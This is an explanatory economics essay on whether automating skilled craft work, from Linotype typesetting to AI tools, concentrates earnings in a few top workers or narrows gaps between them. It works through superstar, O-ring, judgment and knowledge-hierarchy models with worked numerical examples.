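# Does automating skilled craft work concentrate earnings in a few workers?

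## What the claim says, and three things it can mean

Craft work depends on skill that a person builds up over years of practice, as in older crafts like weaving, glassblowing and typesetting and current ones like programming and illustration. Machines have been taking over parts of such work since the eighteenth century, and economists disagree about which workers gain. Some think most of the rewards go to the few who keep the hardest skills. Others think machines help weaker workers more than stronger ones and so narrow the gap between them, and still others think the whole craft loses value, even for its most skilled workers.

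Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. "A few workers win most" can mean three different things, and the same pay records can support one and contradict another.

### A craft and its tasks

Until the late 1880s printers set type by hand, much as they had in the sixteenth century. A compositor picked single metal letters out of a divided case and stood them side by side in a small tray. He slipped thin pieces of metal between the words until the line was exactly the right length, which printers call justifying. When the tray was full, after about thirteen lines, he moved its contents to a longer one. Later he took a proof, checked it against the manuscript, corrected the errors, made up the pages and locked each one into a metal frame. After printing he put every letter back in its compartment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1929), which describes these steps, judged that the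 work took wide general knowledge as well as quick hands.

Each of these activities is a task, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Expertise is what a worker needs to be able to do a task, and it has to be scarce to be worth anything. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist David Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both keep vehicles from hitting people, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as guards tomorrow, but not the reverse. A wage premium is pay above what the same worker could earn in ordinary work elsewhere. Autor lists typesetting among the skills that once earned a large premium but no longer do.

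Automation is the transfer of a task from workers to a machine or program. It rarely takes over a whole job at once. The Linotype, which spread through American newspapers in the 1890s, cast a full line of type from a keyboard. It took over picking out the type and justifying the lines, while people still handled proofs, corrections and page make-up. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, reported that hand compositors averaged no more than 1,000 ems an hour (an em, the trade's unit of quantity, is a square of the type's own height) and machine operators 4,000 to 6,000.

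It matters which tasks are automated because an occupation bundles tasks together. In the model in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter, and automating it lets in people who can do the others but not that one.

### Three claims under one name

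The weakest form of the claim is that workers who stay in the craft earn more on average than its workers did before. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines take over the simpler tasks, the less expert workers leave and the expertise of those who remain becomes more valuable. For example, the average pay of American bookkeepers rose as their numbers fell. But average pay can rise even if everyone left in the craft earns the same amount.

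A different claim is that the gap between the best and the rest widens. The usual measure is the ratio of top pay to median pay. The gap was modest in hand typesetting. William Barnes and others, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes, wrote in 1887 that forty years earlier a printer who set 1,200 ems an hour had counted as fairly quick, while 1,700 was "wonderful" and 2,000 seemed physically impossible. Before the Linotype, newspapers paid compositors by the thousand ems, so a printer who set 1,700 an hour earned about 40 per cent more per hour than one who set 1,200.

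The third claim is that a small share of the craft's workers receives most of its total earnings, and only this claim should be called winner-take-most. Its measure is the top share, the part of all earnings in the craft that goes to, say, the best-paid tenth of workers. The economists' superstar model is an argument for this claim. In that model, small differences in talent become large differences in earnings once the best workers can serve a much larger market.

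The gap and the top share are easy to confuse, and a little arithmetic shows how far apart they lie. Let *p* be the fraction of workers in the top group and *r* the ratio of their average pay to the average pay of everyone else. The top group's share of earnings is then

*pr* / (1 − *p* + *pr*).

A craft can become much more unequal and still be far from winner-take-most. If the best tenth of workers earn twice as much per person as the others, they receive 18 per cent of total earnings. If they earn three times as much, a gap anyone in the trade would notice, they receive 25 per cent. They receive half only when they earn nine times as much.

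### A craft of one hundred workers

Suppose a craft has 100 workers. The 10 best earn 100 each, and the other 90 earn 50 each. A machine then takes over part of the work. Of the 90 ordinary workers, 60 leave for other jobs, where they earn 40 each, and 30 stay and earn 60 each. The 10 best now earn 120 each.

| | Before | After: those still in the craft | After: all who began in it |
|---|---|---|---|
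| Workers | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Mean pay | 55 | 75 | 54 |
| Middle worker's pay | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Pay of the ten best, as a multiple of middle pay | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of earnings going to the ten best | 18% | 40% | 22% |

Mean pay within the craft has risen by 20, more than a third. Part of that rise is a composition effect, a change in average pay that comes from who stays and who leaves, with no change in any one person's pay. The sixty who left were all on low pay, so their leaving would have raised the craft's mean from 55 to 62.5 even if the remaining forty had been paid the same as before. This effect accounts for 7.5 of the 20, and actual pay rises account for the other 12.5.

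Everyone who stayed in the craft got the same rise of a fifth, so the best still earn twice what the others earn. Yet the ten best workers' share of the craft's earnings has risen from 18 to 40 per cent, because there are fewer people left to share with. Those ten used to be a tenth of the craft and are now a quarter of it. A statistician who tracks the top tenth would now count only four of them, who earn 480 out of 3,000, and would report that the top share had fallen from 18 to 16 per cent. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes a top share for a shrinking craft has to say whether it covers a fixed number of people or a fixed fraction.

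This is not winner-take-most by either measure. To hold more than half of what the craft pays, the ten would each have to earn over 180, three times what each of the other stayers earns. To hold more than half of what the original hundred earn, they would each have to earn over 420.

The top workers' share of earnings can also rise when their own pay doesn't. Suppose nobody leaves, the top ten still earn 100 each, and the pay of the other ninety falls from 50 to 20. The share of the ten rises from 18 to 36 per cent, and they now earn five times as much as each of the others, but the craft's total earnings have almost halved.

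### Survivors and original workers

In the last column of the table, the answer depends on whether one follows the workers who stayed or everyone who began in the craft. Among those still on the craft's payroll after the machine arrives, average pay is much higher and the gap is unchanged. Among all hundred people, average pay is slightly lower and the gap is 50% wider, since the middle person is now a leaver earning 40.

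Wage statistics for an occupation normally cover whoever holds the job on the day of the count, so they leave out people who have lost it. This can distort average pay substantially. In April 2020 the pandemic cut US payrolls by 20.5 million, and average hourly earnings rose by $1.34, to $30.01. Beach (2020), in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*, warned that the increase reflected the loss of lower-paid workers from the payrolls.

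Typesetting has the same problem. Barnett reports that the number of regular printers fell from 1,512 to 968 in fifteen New York offices that brought in the Linotype. In the ten largest American cities, Linotype operators' hourly pay in 1904 was about 20 per cent above that of hand compositors in 1891, so they earned roughly the old day's wage, or somewhat more, in eight hours instead of ten. The men who could not find work were mostly older printers who had specialised in plain text and could not work the machine fast enough. Some moved to small towns that still set type by hand and others left printing, and the comparison leaves out their later earnings. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers which had mechanised around 1895 employed as many printers as before by 1900, but these may not have been the same people.

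The contrast was starker in Melbourne, though it supports a weaker inference. According to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in the city, *The Age* and *The Argus* discharged more than two-thirds of their composing staff because of the Linotype, while operators at the Melbourne *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week in 1926, about three times the basic male wage. The discharged men and the highly paid operators worked for different papers, so these figures do not show what happened to any one group.

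Following the original workers requires records that track each person from job to job. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses such records for the whole of Sweden. It compares people of working age in 1985 whose occupations later shrank sharply (by at least a quarter, going by American employment figures) with similar people in other occupations. Those who started in a declining occupation lost between 2 and 5 per cent of their earnings on average up to 2013, including those who moved to other work. Sweden's retraining programmes may have helped to keep this loss small. But a small average loss can combine large individual losses and gains. The hundred workers in the example lose about 2 per cent on average, though sixty of them lose a fifth of their pay and forty gain a fifth.

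The Swedish losses were also uneven. People in the bottom third of their occupation's pay in 1985 lost 8 to 11 per cent. This is the opposite of what the simplest theory predicts. Edin and colleagues illustrate that theory with typists who can become cashiers. If workers can switch freely, a bad typist gives up little by switching, but the best typists are unlikely to all be the best cashiers, so they should lose most. They explain the actual pattern by arguing that switching is difficult, but less so for people who will be good at the new job.

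For AI, the evidence so far is a projection. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) used a long-running American survey of wages and job changes to estimate how good people are at 38 kinds of task, then modelled what would happen if language models took over one of them, processing and analysing records. Average pay rises in the occupations that depend most on that task, such as financial clerks, but it falls for the people who already held those jobs. Those who were there because they were good with records leave and earn less, while others stay and earn more as they spend more of the day on customers and coordination. People whom the record-keeping had deterred also move in, and their pay counts only in the occupation's new average. The size of this reshuffle is doubtful, because only 18 per cent of workers in the model stay in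 their occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 per cent in the survey.

Workers who stay in their occupation can still lose. In a newer version, Freund and Mann (2026) let AI do part of many tasks at once, and the people who gain most and those who lose most both stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of the losers stay because AI has also reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would otherwise move to.

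### Workers and owners

All these measures describe how pay is divided among workers. They don't measure how income is split between workers and the owners of the machines. Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* notes that economists call the first the distribution within labour's share of income, and the second the split between capital's share and labour's. The two can move independently. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) treat a fall in labour's share of national income as a first-order effect of automation, whatever happens to the ranking of workers.

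Suppose that customers of the hundred-worker craft spend 6,000 on its products both before and after the machine arrives. Workers used to receive 5,500 of that and now receive 3,000. The other 3,000 goes to the firms that own the machines, which must pay for the machines out of it. The ten best workers now get 40 per cent of the craft's pay, but their share of the trade's whole income, which is what customers spend, has risen only from 17 to 20 per cent. The machine owners' share has grown much more.

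Owners do not always keep the savings from automation. In 1896 an American printing journal, which Barnett quotes, complained that employers were foolishly passing the savings from typesetting machines on to the public. It guessed that fewer than one in ten of those who had installed the machines made more profit than when their type was set by hand.

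## The argument that a few workers take most of the rewards

Suppose woodcarvers rough out each block and then cut the detail, and a machine takes over the roughing-out. The argument that a few carvers will then get most of the trade's earnings has four premises.

1. Machines take the easier tasks. Roughing out goes first because it needs less skill than the detail.
2. The work that remains is harder, and it becomes more valuable. Buyers now pay mainly for the detail, and the carver has the whole day for it.
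3. Skill at that work is uneven. Most people in the trade can rough out a block, but few can carve a convincing hand.
4. A strong worker, freed from routine, can supply far more buyers, including some who used to go to weaker carvers.

Harder work and uneven skill are enough to produce a gap in pay, but not enough to give the best tenth of carvers most of the earnings. They would have to earn more than nine times as much per person as everyone else, and few carvers are nine times as good as their neighbours. Most of that difference has to come from the number of buyers each one serves.

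The time a carving machine saves concentrates earnings when the market is too small for everyone's extra output and buyers choose the better carver. If roughing out filled three quarters of the day, a carver with the machine can finish four times as many pieces, but so can every other carver who has one. If they all find buyers for the extra pieces, their relative earnings stay the same.

### Who makes the argument

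The Economist's *How AI will divide the best from the rest* (2025) applies the argument to AI. The article acknowledges that early experiments found the largest gains among weaker workers, but argues that this effect won't last in simple jobs because software will take over the work itself. Self-checkout machines did this to cashiers, whose pay stagnated once the job needed less skill. In complex work, people still have to judge what the software produces, and the article predicts that those with the best judgment will pull ahead. At the law firm A&O Shearman, for example, AI tools now do much of the routine work that associates and paralegals used to do. The firm's head of AI reports that top performers are best at using the tools for strategic decisions.

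The article bases this argument on three studies. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists but had no measurable effect on the bottom third. Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. Profits rose by more than 15 per cent among the stronger entrepreneurs and fell among those already struggling. Alex Kim and co-authors had people use AI to analyse companies' earnings calls before investing $1,000 in a simulated portfolio. Returns rose by nearly 10 per cent for sophisticated investors and by 2 per cent for the others.

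In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the first of these studies, and asked for its withdrawal. That study had found the largest effect and was the closest to skilled technical work. The other two still support the premise that people differ in how well they use AI's output, but they provide little evidence on whether the stronger ones take over the weaker ones' customers. Everyone in the investment experiment had the same $1,000, so it could show a gap in returns but not a concentration of business.

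Journalists have since made a looser version of the claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) used data from the AI company Anthropic to argue that the real divide is between experienced AI users and newcomers. A few months later, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) contrasted power users, who build software and companies with AI, with ordinary people, who get a better search engine. But experience with a tool differs from the hardest skills of a craft. Newcomers gain that experience by using the tool, so the gap may close as they do.

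Coey (2026) expects two groups to prosper. In his model, a product needs an automatable task and a bottleneck task that AI can't do, and output equals the smaller of the two amounts. One group uses AI to do the automatable task on an enormous scale, for instance by directing many coding agents. The other does the bottleneck task. Only the first group clearly gains by working at a larger scale than before. The bottleneck workers gain because demand for their work rises, and there could be many of them.

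### Rosen's superstars

Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the economic theory behind the premise about buyers in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). According to Clement's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (2002), Rosen wanted to explain why top performers earn so much more than second-tier ones when most of the audience can barely hear the difference.

Rosen's answer needs two conditions. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. A series of mediocre singers, he wrote, "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". The second is that the seller can serve another buyer at little extra cost. Most people once heard no singer better than the best one in their town, but the phonograph let Enrico Caruso reach listeners around the world with about the same effort as singing to one audience.

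An example with two carvers shows how the conditions work together. Buyers value a piece by the better carver at 10 and a piece by the other at 9. Each carver makes 100 pieces by hand. There are far more than 200 buyers, so both carvers can charge the full value, and they earn 1,000 and 900.

Now suppose that copying a piece costs nothing and the market has 10,000 buyers, so either carver could supply all of them. If the better carver charges 10, the weaker one can charge 5 and take every sale, since a buyer gains 4 by paying 5 for a piece worth 9 and gains nothing by paying 10 for a piece worth 10. The better carver has to lower the price in response, and the two undercut each other until the weaker carver's price reaches zero. Each buyer will still pay up to 1 for the better version, so the better carver charges 1 (or a penny less), sells to all 10,000 and earns about 10,000. The weaker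 carver earns nothing. Before copying was possible, the same difference in quality, about a tenth, produced a difference in pay of only about a tenth.

In this example the winner earns the difference in value multiplied by the number of buyers:

earnings of the best = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) × *N*

Market size therefore matters as much as talent, because free copying makes the best worker rich only if it also opens up a much larger market. With 1,000 buyers, the better carver earns 1,000, the same as by hand. With 500 buyers, the better carver earns 500 and the other still earns nothing, so both are worse off than by hand, even though one now has all of the craft's earnings.

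The better carver's earnings also depend on the difference in talent between the two carvers. If they were equally good, competition would push the price to zero, and even a carver who served the whole market would earn nothing. Adler notes in *Stardom and Talent* that when many artists are equally talented, the one who serves the whole market is poor. A tool can therefore hurt the best worker by helping the second best. If software raises the second carver's pieces from 9 to 9.5, the better carver can charge only 0.5 and earns 5,000. The second carver still sells nothing, so the whole gain goes to buyers. Autor (2026) notes in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that, in superstar models generally, improving the less talented workers reduces the scarcity value of those above them.

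Many levels of automation lie between handwork and free copying, and a craft can stay at one of them permanently. Suppose that better tools let each of two carvers make 4,000 pieces. Together they supply 8,000 of the 10,000 buyers, so neither has to cut prices. They earn 40,000 and 36,000, forty times as much as before, and the ratio between their earnings is unchanged. The weaker carver's earnings are at risk once the better carver can supply most of the market alone.

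Michele Boldrin and David Levine, whose work Clement also describes, found a similar sequence in a model with perfect competition. Cheaper reproduction first raises all entertainers' pay at the same rate, then crowds out the least able, and eventually leaves the best one with the whole market. As in the carvers' price war, the winner's pay is far out of proportion to a small advantage in skill.

The example of the two carvers also assumes that all buyers rank them in the same order. If some buyers preferred the second carver's style, that carver would keep those buyers. Many crafts don't meet the condition on cost either. A typeface or a finished program costs almost nothing to copy, but a carver who makes each piece to order, or a programmer who repairs one firm's system, spends new hours on every customer. Most of the evidence for superstar effects comes from work that is easy to copy,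 such as entertainment.

Adler's own explanation of stardom doesn't depend on differences in talent. He thinks many artists are good enough to be stars. People enjoy art more as they learn more about it, and they benefit from learning about the same artists as everyone else. If he is right, a few workers could take most of the earnings in a craft without being the best at anything, and the hardest skills would have little to do with their success. This seems more plausible for singers than for translators or programmers, whose customers mostly want the work done well and do not much care whom other customers hire.

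Economists classify Rosen's theory as an assignment model, in which the best workers are matched to the largest markets or firms. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) traces these models from Jan Tinbergen's work in the 1950s to recent studies of chief executives' pay.

### Why the remaining work should become more valuable

Rosen explains how a small gap in talent can become a large gap in pay, but he doesn't cover what happens when machines take over some of a worker's tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) does, and its model is the best support for the premise that the work left to people becomes more valuable.

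The argument starts from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer argued that in some kinds of production the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad component ruins everything. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works.

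In Gans and Goldfarb's version, each worker has a fixed amount of time, and the quality of a task done by hand is the worker's skill times the time spent on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, whoever uses it, and takes none of the worker's time, so the worker spends more time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a job has two tasks, and output is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other. Two workers, with skills of 3 and 2, split their day evenly between the tasks. The stronger worker reaches a quality of 1.5 on both, for an output of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the weaker worker reaches 1 on both, for an output of 1. If a machine takes over one task and does it at quality 1, both workers spend the whole day on the other, and their outputs become 1 × 3 = 3 and 1 × 2 = 2.

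| | By hand | With the machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger worker | 2.25 | 3 | 33% |
| Weaker worker | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Ratio | 2.25 | 1.5 | |

Both workers gain. The stronger one gains even though the machine does its task worse than that worker used to, at 1 instead of 1.5, because the freed half-day adds more to output than the lower quality takes away. In a two-task job, the machine helps only if its quality is more than a quarter of the worker's skill, or above 0.75 for the stronger worker and 0.5 for the weaker. A machine of quality 0.6 would raise the weaker worker's output to 1.2, but the stronger worker would produce more without it.

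But the ratio between the two has fallen from 2.25 to 1.5. In general, a worker who is 1.5 times as skilled at each of *n* tasks produces 1.5 to the power *n* times as much, and if machines do *k* of the tasks equally well for everybody, the power drops to *n* − *k*. Small differences in skill matter so much in Kremer's model because they multiply across tasks. In a job with ten tasks, a worker who is 10 per cent better at each is 2.6 times as productive. If machines do nine of the ten, the same worker is only 1.1 times as productive.

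The absolute difference can still grow. If the machine's quality were 2, the outputs would be 6 and 4, a gap of 2, up from 1.25 by hand. The ratio would still be 1.5, which is lower than by hand, so inequality measured by ratios would fall even though the gap in pay had widened.

So the model supports the premise that remaining work becomes more valuable, but it goes against the claim that earnings concentrate. It assumes that each worker is equally good at every task, whereas *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) examines workers who are better at one task than the other. Gans and Goldfarb weren't arguing for concentration. They were criticizing indices that add up how many of a job's tasks AI can do and treat the total as a measure of the threat to that job. When output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, such indices overstate how many workers machines will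 displace.

In the model, earnings can become concentrated if demand for the product does not grow. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would spend their time on the other 10 per cent. Gans agrees that lawyers might use the time saved to serve clients better and attract more of them, but says there might also be less legal work to share among them. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

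This changes the result for the two workers above. By hand they made 3.25 between them, and the stronger worker can now make 3 alone. If buyers want no more than 3.25, a firm that has to pay for a desk and a machine for each employee would keep the stronger worker and have little reason to keep the other, who would be needed for the last 0.25 at most. The stronger worker's share of output would rise from 69 per cent to at least 92 per cent. The machine and the workers' skills are the same as before, so the concentration comes from a market that is too small for both workers.

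Firms can also concentrate the work by changing which tasks each job includes. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a firm may keep its top job intact when AI arrives and abolish the less expert job that used to include the automated task. This fits The Economist's account of law firms, where AI does work that associates and paralegals used to do.

### Why skill at the remaining work should be uneven

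Gans and Goldfarb assume that some workers are better than others. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) argue why we should expect people to differ greatly at the work that machines don't do.

Their worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the worker spots something to improve with probability γ, which they call opportunity judgment, and carries it out. When the worker can see nothing more to improve, the work is finished. If each improvement is worth *M* after the effort it costs, the expected value of the whole process is

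*V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ).

Small differences in judgment make large differences in this value. A designer who spots an improvement 50% of the time produces *M*, one who spots it 80% of the time produces 4*M*, and one who spots it 90% of the time produces 9*M*. Each improvement opens the way to another round, so designers with better judgment keep going for longer.

A tool such as design software makes each improvement cheaper and better. It replaces much of the skill needed to make the improvement, such as drawing and calculating, but not the judgment to see what to improve. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality may first fall, as the tool makes up for poor execution, and later rise again, as differences in judgment matter more.

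Suppose that two designers each keep making improvements until they fail to spot another. The strong designer gains 2 from each improvement and spots the next one eight times in ten, for an average total of 8. The weak designer gains 1 and spots the next one half the time, for an average total of 1. A tool that makes each improvement worth 2 to either designer leaves the strong one at 8 and raises the weak one to 2, so the gap falls from 7 to 6. A better tool that makes each improvement worth 3 raises the totals to 12 and 3, and the gap grows to 9. In this simple version, only the absolute gap grows. The ratio falls from 8 to 4 with the first tool and stays at 4 with the second, much as it does in *O-Ring Automation*.

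Agrawal and colleagues use this to reconcile two sets of findings. Computers have been in offices for decades and have increased inequality, while AI often reduces it within the firms that adopt it. They suggest that AI may still be in the early stage, but they don't present this as a forecast. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), a magazine article for the International Monetary Fund, they write that AI could reverse the growth in inequality or make it worse.

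The argument depends on people continuing to supply the judgment. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* itself treats generative AI as a tool that supplies some judgment as well as execution. If AI could suggest the next improvement to everyone, weak designers would keep improving their work for as long as strong ones, and their results would converge.

### Experts, their teams and AI

The models so far treat workers individually, but much skilled work happens in firms, where junior people do most of it and pass the difficult cases up to someone senior. Economists call such firms knowledge hierarchies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a model of them.

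Each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that he or she can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who spend their time on the problems their workers can't handle. Each request for help takes up a fraction *h* of the time it takes to work on one problem. A solver can therefore support

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

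workers whose knowledge is *z*. If the workers can solve half their problems and a request takes half a unit of time, a solver can support four of them. A solver who knows how to handle 90 per cent of problems produces 0.9 when working alone. With the team, all four workers succeed 90 per cent of the time and output is 3.6. This is a milder form of Rosen's effect. The solver's knowledge reaches more problems than one person could take on, but only as many as the solver has time to hear about.

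In the model, firms rent computing power to create identical AI agents. There is more computing power than people can use, so some agents work alone, and the rent for an agent settles at what it produces that way. The effect on pay depends on how much the agents know and whether they can work alone or only give advice.

Ide and Talamàs illustrate their results with knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *h* equal to a half. They compare "basic" AI, which knows as much as a typical worker (*z* = 0.425), with "advanced" AI, which knows as much as a solver (*z* = 0.85). Their formulas give these levels of pay for the people at the two ends of the scale:

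| | Least knowledgeable | Most knowledgeable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 4.4 |
| Basic AI that works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 | 7.5 |
| Advanced AI that works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 | 4.7 |
| Basic AI that only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 | 3.7 |
| Advanced AI that only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.5 |

Basic AI that works alone produces the pattern The Economist described. The least knowledgeable people compete with AI agents for routine work. They also lose their best advisers, because the top experts now prefer to supervise agents. The experts gain because routine labour has become cheap.

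When the agents know as much as a solver, the people who know least gain because they can get expert help cheaply, and the people who know most gain because they have better agents to supervise. People in between, close to the AI's level, lose. Someone who can solve 85 per cent of problems earned 1.00 before and earns 0.85 afterwards, because an agent can now do the same.

AI that can only advise has the opposite effect. It can't compete for routine work, and its advice is free because some of it always sits idle. The least skilled workers gain the most. The top experts face less demand for their advice, and if the AI is advanced, they earn much less than before. Ide and Talamàs point out that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a rule that limited AI to advice would make earnings more equal but reduce output.

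The top experts don't take most of the rewards, even in the case that suits them best. The best-paid tenth of people receive about 19 per cent of all pay before basic AI arrives and about 24 per cent after it. The most knowledgeable person's pay is 2.00 in both rows where AI works alone, because the formula for their pay reduces to 1/*h*. More capable agents don't raise it, so the top expert would have to answer questions faster to earn more. A population with a few brilliant people and many mediocre ones would give different shares, but the top person's pay would still be limited to 1/*h*.

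The model comes closest to a few workers taking most of the rewards in an extension where computing power is so plentiful that there isn't enough work for all the agents. Everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve. But the most knowledgeable people don't always gain from AI. They are certain to lose if it knows everything, and they can lose from less capable AI if asking for help takes so much time that teams were already small before AI.

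The evidence for the part of the model that favours experts is thin. Ide and Talamàs cite Toner-Rodgers's study of materials scientists, which MIT disowned a few months later. They also cite a study by Berger and co-authors, who found that American employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Job advertisements measure hiring, not pay, and other things also changed in those years.

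In his lecture notes, Autor calls the model "formally elegant" but also "profoundly reductive", and finds its relevance unclear. One reason to doubt its relevance to crafts is that it puts all knowledge on a single scale, so anyone higher up can solve every problem that someone lower down can. But a master illustrator may be worse than a junior at some parts of the job, and AI fails at some things that beginners find easy.

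### Which premise each model supports

Rosen's model supports the premise that strong workers can supply far more buyers, and it is the only one of the four models in which that alone gives one person the whole market. This requires that copying be cheap and that buyers agree on who is best. *O-Ring Automation* supports the premise that the remaining work becomes more valuable, but in its model the ratio between strong and weak workers narrows unless demand is fixed. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* supports the premise that skill at the remaining work is uneven, as long as AI doesn't supply the judgment too. Ide and Talamàs support the premises that expert work becomes more valuable and that experts reach further when AI does routine work by itself, though the expert's time limits that reach.

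None of the models gives a reason to believe that machines take over the easier tasks first. Rosen's model doesn't include tasks. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a machine can take over any task it does well enough, and in Agrawal and colleagues' model, the tool takes over execution by definition. Ide and Talamàs let the AI's level of knowledge vary, and when they set it high, the less expert solvers have to go back to routine work.

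## The argument that automation narrows the gap between workers

The argument that automation concentrates earnings depends on workers still differing in skill at the tasks left to them, which they may not if AI supplies judgment as well as execution. On the rival view, a tool that carries the know-how of the best workers lets weaker ones do work they couldn't do before, so expertise becomes less scarce and its price falls. The result is levelling, a narrower gap in output or pay between weaker and stronger workers in the same job.

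Suppose an expert's daily output is worth 100 and a beginner's 60. A tool raises the beginner's to 90 but does nothing for the expert, who already has the skills it provides. At the old prices, the expert would earn 1.1 times as much as the beginner, down from 1.7. But prices would probably fall, because each beginner produces 50% more and newcomers can enter the trade. If prices fell by 25%, the expert would earn 75, which is 25% less than before, and the beginner would earn 67.5, which is 12.5% more.

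London's cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps have reduced that advantage by giving good routes to anyone with a phone. Experiments in which novices gain most from AI suggest that the same could happen in office work.

### Autor's case for a larger middle class

In his 2024 essay, Autor argues that AI could reverse what computers did to the labour market. Twentieth-century factories and offices needed many people who could follow exact procedures, such as machinists, typists and bookkeepers. Computers follow procedures more cheaply than people do, so that skill lost much of its value. Doctors, lawyers and engineers gained because computers brought them information quickly but couldn't replace their judgment, which nobody could write down as the explicit rules that programs needed.

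AI learns from examples, so it can offer something like judgment. Autor calls it an "inversion technology" whose guidance could let people without elite training make some of the decisions that only doctors, lawyers and programmers make now. He expects this would make earnings more equal and bring down the cost of health care, education and legal advice.

Autor's main example is American nurse practitioners, and it doesn't involve AI. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, as only doctors once could. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay in 2022 was $125,900. Better electronic records helped, but Autor gives most of the credit to the nurses and doctors who set up the training and certification and won changes to the rules against opposition from the American Medical Association.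 So work can open up to more people and still pay them well, though it may take a long political fight. The example doesn't show whether doctors earn less than they otherwise would have.

Autor expects AI to help people who already have a foundation of training, not to let just anyone do expert work. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his old house with the help of a YouTube video. An electrician might find the video useful, but an amateur risks a shock or a fire as soon as the job differs from the video. Trained workers also have to learn to use AI. He cites an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors, who gave radiologists an AI at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. Their diagnoses didn't improve, because they often overruled the AI's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

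The outcome also depends on how people use AI. Autor describes his thesis as "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which he co-directs, distinguishes uses that extend workers' expertise from uses that commodify it. In the future he fears, the owners of AI patents receive most of the wealth and people have only generic labour to sell, for pay that might also be level but would be low.

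Autor and six Google researchers have since tested an AI drafting assistant on 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Nordqvist's *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (2026) reports that the assistant raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. When the lawyers later worked without AI, mainly the experienced ones showed better judgment. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, adds that lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors while using the tool but were, on average, no better without it. The assistant therefore narrowed the gap between junior and senior lawyers while they used it and may have widened it once they stopped. But only 24 junior lawyers took the unaided test, 7 of them in the comparison group, and Google supplied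 the tool and paid for the experiment.

### Simplifying a task and automating it

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use a model of the American labour market to estimate how far the gap might narrow, which Autor's essay doesn't do. They distinguish three things that AI can do to a task. Automation hands the task to a machine. Augmentation makes everyone faster at it by the same proportion. Simplification lowers the skill that the task requires, so it helps only people who fell short of the requirement.

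The same software can automate a task in one office and simplify it in another. A program automates the drafting of a contract when it writes the contract by itself. If the program only suggests clauses and catches mistakes while a junior lawyer writes, it simplifies the drafting. A person still does the simplified work, but more people can do it.

The model rates skills and requirements on a scale from 1 to 7. If a worker's skill *h* is below a task's requirement *r*, the shortfall multiplies the worker's output by

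exp(−0.044 × (*r* − *h*)²).

A worker whose skill is one step below a task's requirement produces 4 per cent less, while a gap of two steps reduces output by 16 per cent and three steps by 33 per cent. Suppose a task requires a verbal skill of 5 and a novice has 3. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the novice's loss shrinks from 16 per cent to 4, and output rises by 14 per cent. An expert with a skill of 5 gains nothing. The losses multiply across the model's five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), so for a novice who is two steps short on all five, lowering every requirement by one step almost doubles output. Simplifying tasks doesn't close the gap completely, because in the model more skilled people do every task better, even an easy one.

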